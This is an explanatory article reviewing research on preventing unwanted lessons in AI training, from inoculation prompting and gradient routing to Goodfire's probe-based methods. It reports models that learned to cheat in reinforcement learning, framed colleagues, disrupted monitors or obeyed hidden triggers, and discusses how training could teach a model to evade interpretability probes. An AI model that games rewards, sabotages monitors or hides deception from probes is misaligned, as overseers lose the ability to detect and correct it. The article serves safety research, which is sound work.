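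Outside researchers could not check the result directly because Anthropic does not release Claude's parameters or training tasks. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. When the prompt described the tricks and told the models not to use them, all four models still learned to cheat in most runs. When the researchers supplied the information only through documents, the two Olmo models learned to cheat but OpenAI's two gpt-oss models did not.

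The table shows how often the Olmo models misbehaved after learning about the tricks from documents. The average covers six tests, including the two shown.

| Model and run | Average | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

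Most of the misbehaviour came from one test, framing a colleague, which accounts for 10.8 of the 12.8 points in the first run's average. The researchers also trained honest counterparts in the same way, but with the tricks disabled. The larger Olmo model was clearly more misaligned than its counterpart. The difference was less certain for the smaller one, whose counterpart had also become slightly worse. In contrast to Anthropic's result, the documents alone made two of the four models more misaligned, so cheating may not explain the whole increase.

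Golechha and colleagues then trained the smaller Olmo model with six versions of the instructions, some forbidding cheating and others allowing or requesting it. The model learned to cheat with all six, and soonest with those that requested it. They found no clear benefit from inoculation, and the highest rates of framing a colleague and disrupting a monitor came from runs with inoculation prompts. This is weak evidence against the method, because they ran each version only once and the training settings may have limited misalignment in every run. But the study does show that a developer can't assume Anthropic's result will carry over to another model.

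### The behaviour can return

An inoculated model has still learned the unwanted behaviour and can produce it on request. Tan and colleagues found that inoculated models also occasionally gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions. A short statement about the security of the model's code could bring back broad misalignment, even though the statement did not ask for anything harmful.

Dubiński and colleagues examined this weakness with three datasets. Inoculation removed misaligned answers to the standard test questions, but adding the training instruction to those questions brought them back. Harmless instructions with a similar form could do the same, even when they meant the opposite. The researchers also tested the insecure code that users had requested for teaching, which had seemed not to cause emergent misalignment. GPT-4.1 trained on this code gave misaligned answers when the test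 questions mentioned an educational purpose.

The problem was smaller when the training answers came from the model itself or included its reasoning, but neither change eliminated it. Reinforcement learning usually trains a model on its own answers and reasoning, so these experiments may overstate the risk in commercial training.

Diluting bad examples with good ones had the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20 percent insecure code and 80 percent helpful conversations. Fewer than 0.4 percent of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but the rate was 22.3 percent when it was told to format its answers as Python code. Models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 good conversations could still misbehave when the prompt resembled code. A developer who uses any of these remedies should also test the model with prompts that look like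 the bad training data.

Gradient routing is safer in this respect if the developer deletes the reserved parameters, because no prompt can then bring back what they contained. Only the knowledge that leaked into the rest of the network remains. However, gradient routing makes the training run more complicated, while anyone who can edit a dataset can use inoculation prompting.

### Someone must name the pattern first

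Both methods require the developer to know what the model should not learn. For gradient routing, someone has to label at least part of the unwanted material, although absorption can extend the effect to related text. For inoculation prompting, the instruction has to describe the behaviour. Tan and colleagues replaced an instruction about subtle errors in code with a similarly worded one that did not mention errors, and the new instruction did nothing to prevent emergent misalignment.

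The success of "malicious, evil assistant" on three datasets suggests that the description can be fairly general. Tan and colleagues also trained a model on examples in which a secret marker in the prompt triggered misaligned behaviour. Telling the model that it was evil when the prompt contained "an unusual token", without specifying which token, largely prevented the marker from working. Telling it only that it was learning an unusual behaviour was much less effective.

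Even a general description would miss many faults. Tülu 3's developers had no reason to write an instruction about formal vocabulary before Murray and colleagues traced the model's unrequested code to formal words such as "elucidate". Once they know about the link, they could edit the examples responsible, adding an instruction to answer formal questions with code, and train the model again. Nobody seems to have tested this on such habits, and adding training examples of formal questions with ordinary answers might work just as well.

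## Can developers inspect each training update and choose what the model keeps?

Goodfire wants developers to find unwanted patterns during training, without having to name them in advance. Developers would examine how each example would change the inside of the model and keep only some of the changes. The company calls this intentional design. It depends on interpretability, the study of what the numbers inside a neural network represent.

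Goodfire's earlier essay *On Optimism for Interpretability* gives an example of the problem. In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT extremely flattering. Expert testers had told OpenAI before the release that the model's behaviour felt "off", but the company knew little about what the update had changed inside the model.

### The argument for intentional design

In his February 2026 essay for Goodfire, McGrath argues that in ordinary training, developers can include or leave out an example but can't choose which of its many lessons the model learns. They discover unwanted lessons when they test the finished model, then adjust the data and train again. McGrath compares this to an open-loop control system, which acts without measuring the result, like a heater on a timer. He wants developers to be able to correct course during training.

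The usual alternative is to collect data so varied that accidental correlations cancel out. McGrath considers this expensive and unreliable because developers have to guess which correlations to break. Reinforcement learning makes guessing harder because the model produces its own data during training, so nobody can read it in advance.

No person could review every update in a large training run. McGrath imagines a language model doing it, guided by a written constitution that describes what the trained model should learn. He considers this consistent with the bitter lesson because it uses more computation on each update instead of fixed rules. That claim depends on interpretability tools improving with computation as reliably as training does, which nobody has yet shown. Goodfire is building these methods into its commercial platform, Silico. The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*,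 a podcast interview with McGrath and his colleague Dan Balsam, reports that the company has raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion.

### Splitting up the pirate lesson

Goodfire's worked example is the mathematics text written in pirate speech. McGrath uses a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activity into labelled features and scores each one by

average over the text of a × (f · g)

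Here f is the feature's direction in the model's internal activity, a is how active the feature is at a given token, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's internal activity. The product f · g is large when the gradient lies along the feature's direction. A large score therefore suggests that training on the text would change how the model uses that feature.

Features for mathematics and pirate speech both receive high scores, as expected. Features labelled as encouraging language and as transitional phrases beginning with "So" also score highly, though they have little to do with either. If a user complained about the pirate speech, a developer could look up the features with matching labels and try to block only those changes. This would work on one example at a time and need no new data, unlike rewriting the examples in plain English.

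McGrath says that deleting the pirate direction from the gradient eventually fails to block the change. The training text still contains pirate words, so predicting them still reduces the loss, and the model learns to predict them in another way.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose two internal directions make pirate words more likely, and the first is twice as effective as the second. If a and b now stand for how far training has moved the model along each, the model's score for pirate words is

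s = 2a + b

A small training step moves a by 2 units and b by 1, so s rises by 5. If the developer deletes the first direction from the gradient, b still moves by 1 unit and s rises by 1. The model then learns pirate speech a fifth as fast, so the deletion would look successful in a short test, but the model reaches the same point after five times as much training.

McGrath's principle is that developers should avoid "fighting backprop" (backpropagation, which calculates the gradient) and instead change the training problem so that it doesn't push the model to learn the unwanted lesson. He says suitable algorithms exist and names several that inspired Goodfire's work, including gradient routing and the two methods described next.

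### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

Helena Casademunt and colleagues proposed concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025. The developer finds a direction v that represents the unwanted concept and, during fine-tuning, removes it from the model's internal activity h:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

If h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), removing the part of h along v leaves (0, 4). Later layers no longer receive anything along v, so strengthening the concept along v cannot help the model fit the examples. One version finds candidate directions with principal component analysis, which identifies the directions in which activity varies most. Another uses a sparse autoencoder. Both need labels to identify which directions are unwanted.

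*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* reports results for both versions of concept ablation on the insecure code that causes emergent misalignment. Ordinary fine-tuning of a 32-billion-parameter coding model produced misaligned answers to 4.0 percent of general questions, not counting incoherent answers. Concept ablation reduced this to 0.5 percent with principal components and 2.4 percent with a sparse autoencoder. The models also learned the intended task, writing insecure code, less well. They wrote it in 84.8 and 87.3 percent of new coding tasks, respectively, compared with 93.9 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. One likely reason is that the model also used the removed directions for legitimate purposes.

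### Supplying the trait so the model need not learn it

Preventative steering, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025, does the reverse. The developer first calculates a persona vector for a trait such as flattery. The vector is the difference between the model's average internal activity on answers that show the trait and its average on answers that don't. During training, the developer adds the vector to the model's activity, which makes the model more flattering than usual.

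Suppose the training answers have a flattery level of 5 and the model's normal level is 2. If the vector adds 3, the model's output already matches the answers, so matching them doesn't require the model itself to become more flattering. When the developer removes the vector after training, the level should return to 2. Inoculation prompting works on the same principle but adds the trait with an instruction.

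Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tested a closely related form of steering at Goodfire. They planted five traits in the post-training data of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 by altering the answers to 5 percent of the prompts. The traits included cheerfulness, overconfidence and a habit of mentioning goblins. After training, the model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers on one set of tests. Steering substantially reduced the traits overall, but it worked better on some than on others.

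Steering during training worked less well when the researchers tried to make models refuse harmful requests more often. They first steered the model while it processed the preferred answers, some of which complied with harmful requests. The refusal vector had less effect on the model after training, and the researchers suspect the model had learned to bypass the intervention. Steering towards refusal on the rejected answers worked better. Many of those answers were refusals, so the vector accounted for the difference between the two answers instead of opposing what the data taught.

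### Finding the unwanted direction without labels

Both methods need a labelled concept. The May 2026 method in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, called GRASP, looks for the unwanted direction in the model's own weight changes. It has three steps:

1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way, using low-rank adapters.
2. In each adapter, find the strongest single pattern in the weight change. This pattern links one input direction, v, to one output direction, u.
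3. Discard the adapters and fine-tune again from the start, removing that pattern from every gradient G:

G′ = G − (uᵀGv)uvᵀ

The method assumes that a persona pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, while a complex task pushes them in many directions. Suppose there are 100 examples of insecure code, ten for each of ten flaws. Each example pushes the weights one unit towards its own flaw and one unit towards a malicious persona. If these directions are unrelated, the total is 10 units for each flaw and 100 for the persona, so the persona stands out. If all 100 examples had the same flaw, they would all push in the same combined direction, and the method could not separate the flaw from the persona.

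The researchers prove that the identification works under three assumptions: the unwanted factor is consistent, the task is varied, and the original model does not predict the link between them. The third matters because the model makes large changes only for things it did not already predict. The table shows the results for the insecure code, including a version that uses labels to find a direction and removes it from the gradient. The second column excludes incoherent answers and the third includes them.

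| Method | Misaligned, coherent answers only | Misaligned, all answers | Insecure code in new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 59.1% | 93.9% |
| Labelled direction, one pass through the data | 0.6% | 1.0% | 78.8% |
| Labelled direction, two passes | 3.3% | 9.8% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, two passes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, three passes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.3% |

In the labelled version, misalignment fell at first and returned with more training, as Goodfire's essay predicts. GRASP also deletes a direction from the gradient, but misalignment did not return within three passes. GRASP may use better directions, since it derives them from what fine-tuning changed in each of 448 places in the network. However, three passes through 6,000 examples is a short test compared with the post-training of a commercial model.

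The researchers found no misaligned answers out of 800, but they asked only eight different questions, 100 times each, so the trials were not independent. If they had been, the result would mean a true rate below about 0.4 percent with 95 percent confidence (3/800). Dubiński and colleagues also found that a model can pass standard questions like these and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training data.

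GRASP also cut misaligned answers from 2.7 to 0.5 percent in a 1.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on bad medical advice. Removing the same kind of direction from the finished model cut them to 0.3 percent, but that model refused 65 of 800 questions and followed the trained style much less closely on medical questions.

In the third experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the small model on financial advice from Reddit, chosen so that 70 percent of the posts leaned politically right. The probability of a right-leaning answer on unrelated political subjects rose from 33.6 to 47.3 percent with ordinary fine-tuning, but only to 39.7 percent with GRASP. Both methods lowered the score for financial content, from 1.69 out of 5 for the original model to 0.77 with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.99 with GRASP. The paper says that GRASP improved the financial content, but this is true only in comparison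 with ordinary fine-tuning.

The researchers chose datasets that plausibly fit their assumptions. With other data, the strongest pattern might be something the developer wants, such as the polite tone of every answer in a customer service dataset. The method finds a candidate without labels, but someone still has to judge whether to remove it.

### Using a probe as the reward

Goodfire's best-known test of intentional design concerns hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. Checking each claim with a web search is too expensive for large-scale reinforcement learning. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts et al., 2026) instead uses probes, which are small classifiers that read a property from a model's internal activity. The test used Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model and about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers.

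A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, first checked claims in Gemma's answers with web searches, and the researchers trained probes to reproduce its verdicts. One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each is a hallucination. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma receives a separate prompt to maintain, retract or correct it. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections. The reward is that score multiplied by ratings for readability and relevance, so an unreadable correction gets little reward even if its probe score is high.

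During training, the scoring probes read the activity of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the new text. The model in training can't change the frozen copy, so it can influence the reward only through what it writes.

The complete system produced 58 percent fewer hallucinations than the original model. Out of every 100 original hallucinations:

- 10 disappeared because the trained model made fewer false claims to begin with
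- 35 disappeared because corrections placed in the text made the model more careful in the rest of its answer
- 13 disappeared because the model corrected or retracted them
- 42 remained

Training alone therefore accounts for only a 10 percent reduction in what the model writes unaided. The rest of the reduction requires running the probes while the model answers. The full result also requires extra inference computation, because the model writes 32 versions of each correction and the probes select the best. The original Gemma achieved a reduction of roughly 30 percent with the same monitoring and in-text corrections but no reinforcement learning.

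Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,818 on computing rewards with the probes for the first 300 training steps. They estimate that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost $344,064, about 90 times as much. Selecting corrections with the probes also worked better than having Gemma grade its own work in words, by nearly 15 percentage points when there were 256 versions to choose from. This suggests that the model's internal activity contains information about its errors that is missing from its written judgments.

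The scoring probes still worked on the trained model, choosing about as well as they did with the frozen copy, though the researchers checked this in only one run. When the monitoring probes flagged a claim, it was a hallucination 85 percent of the time, but they caught only 56 percent of all hallucinations. The model then fixed or retracted 58 percent of the hallucinations the probes caught, or about a third of the total.

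The trained model's answers contained as many factual claims as before, so it did not improve its score by saying less. Its results on standard tests barely changed, apart from a 2-point drop on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In rare cases, repeated corrections in the text caused the rest of an answer to degenerate. Gemini supplied the training labels and also judged the final results, so a false claim that Gemini marks as true would count as correct in both. The researchers checked its judgments by hand to limit this risk.

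### Predicting what a dataset will teach

Developers can also use interpretability before training. Bhalla and colleagues try to predict faults from the training data, whereas Murray and colleagues trace a faulty response back to the data. Bhalla's team studied Dolci, a public dataset of about 260,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers that Ai2 used to train its Olmo 3 models.

They run both answers in every pair through the model before it trains on them and use a sparse autoencoder to record which features are active. Then they group similar pairs and calculate, for each group and each type of feature,

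Δ = average difference inside the group − average difference outside it

where the difference is how much more the feature appears in the preferred answer than in the rejected one. Suppose, as an invented example, that links are 30 points more common in preferred answers to questions about sensitive subjects but only 5 points more common elsewhere. Δ is then 25 points, and training will probably teach the model to add links when a subject is sensitive. Subtracting the outside average matters because preferred answers may simply be longer and contain more of everything.

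The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 on Dolci with direct preference optimisation and compared the predictions with the actual changes. The predictions explained 90 percent of the variation for groups based on the content of the answers. For groups based on the type of prompt, they explained 58 percent, perhaps because many of these groups contain only about 0.1 percent of the data, or 260 pairs. The test used prompts from Dolci itself and the same kind of features for both prediction and measurement, so it doesn't show how well the method would predict behaviour on unfamiliar prompts or detect a change that the autoencoder has no feature for.

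The predictions revealed faults that ordinary tests could miss. Preference training made models more willing to comply with harmful requests, partly because some preferred answers went along with a fictional setting while the rejected ones refused. This happened in models from 7 to 70 billion parameters, so greater size did not prevent it. Llama also learned to praise users who asked nonsensical questions about physics and to supply links that were almost always invented. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a company post about the research, describes another fault that developers would be unlikely to test for. A group of preference pairs taught the model to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish.

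Correcting these faults was harder than finding them. The most consistent method for safety was to subtract a penalty from the reward:

r′ = r − λs

where r is the original reward, s measures the unwanted concept and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Across four models, this generally increased refusals of harmful requests without making the models refuse many more harmless ones. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement.

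On average, the best method reduced the four narrower faults, which also included recognising the source of benchmark questions, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable. Filtering out the fan fiction did not fully remove the habit, possibly because the earlier supervised data contained many more such examples. Concepts also overlapped, so targeting one kind of formatting, such as bold text, often reduced the model's use of tables and emojis too.

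*Where do LLM values come from*, a project from the MATS research training programme, is a partial outside check on Goodfire's work. The researchers tested a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on 43,960 questions that each pose a choice between two values. Supervised fine-tuning made the model safer and preference training made it less safe again, which agrees with Goodfire's finding about Dolci. But the researchers used different prediction methods, so the project is not a replication of the 90 percent result, and they call their predictions "somewhat inconclusive". Much of the methods' success may come from predicting one general shift towards or away from refusal.

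The project also found that looking inside the model can help predict the effects of training. Training on a dataset of faulty code weakened some of the model's safety-related values. A method based on the model's internal activity predicted this with moderate success, while one that compared only the meaning of the texts could not.

Ai2's (2026) favourable account of Goodfire's research retells the results without repeating the experiments. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) offers related evidence, tracing behaviours back to training data through similar concepts. Its fast approximations worked well but became less accurate under large distribution shifts. Matthew Kowal, who led that work, also co-wrote the Goodfire paper, so the two papers are not fully independent.

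### Can training teach a model to evade the tool?

The main objection to intentional design is that it could ruin the tools it depends on. A probe for deception works only while deception produces the internal activity that the probe learned to detect. If training rewards a low reading, the model can earn the reward by becoming honest or by representing deception differently. In the second case, the model is still deceptive, but the probe no longer detects it.

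Choosing parts of an update has a problem similar to that of penalising a probe's reading. Tools label only some of what an update changes, so training can still fit the data through the parts they don't describe, such as the second direction in the pirate example. The relapse with the labelled direction and the weakened refusal vector are both signs of this in real models. Goodfire acknowledges in its essay that current tools miss much of the structure inside networks and that a feature's meaning can drift during training.

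McGrath's first reply is to run the probe on a frozen copy, as in the hallucination experiment, so that the model being trained gains nothing by rearranging its own internal activity. The model could still learn to write text that misleads the frozen copy, but Gemini, which judged the text separately, also found fewer hallucinations. The experiment supports McGrath's reply, but it covered only one behaviour in a 12-billion-parameter model over 360 training steps. Prasad and colleagues accept that the model might learn to evade the probe with further training. Deception might also be easier to hide than a wrong date, because a web search can't check a model's intentions.

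The second reply is to use one set of interpretability tools for training and another for testing. Training tools must be fast because they run on every example, but tests of the finished model can take longer and be more thorough. McGrath suggests testing with language models that can answer questions about another model's internal activity, and keeping them out of training, though he describes this solution as hypothetical. The two sets of tools may share assumptions, in which case a change that defeats one could defeat the other. If a developer keeps retraining the model until it passes the final test, that test also becomes part of the selection process.

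According to The Cognitive Revolution, Balsam and McGrath agree that their techniques are immature and probably should not yet be used on the most advanced models. Predicting what a dataset will teach is less risky. If developers use a prediction tool only to find bad examples and remove or rewrite them, the model gets no reward for changing what the tool detects.
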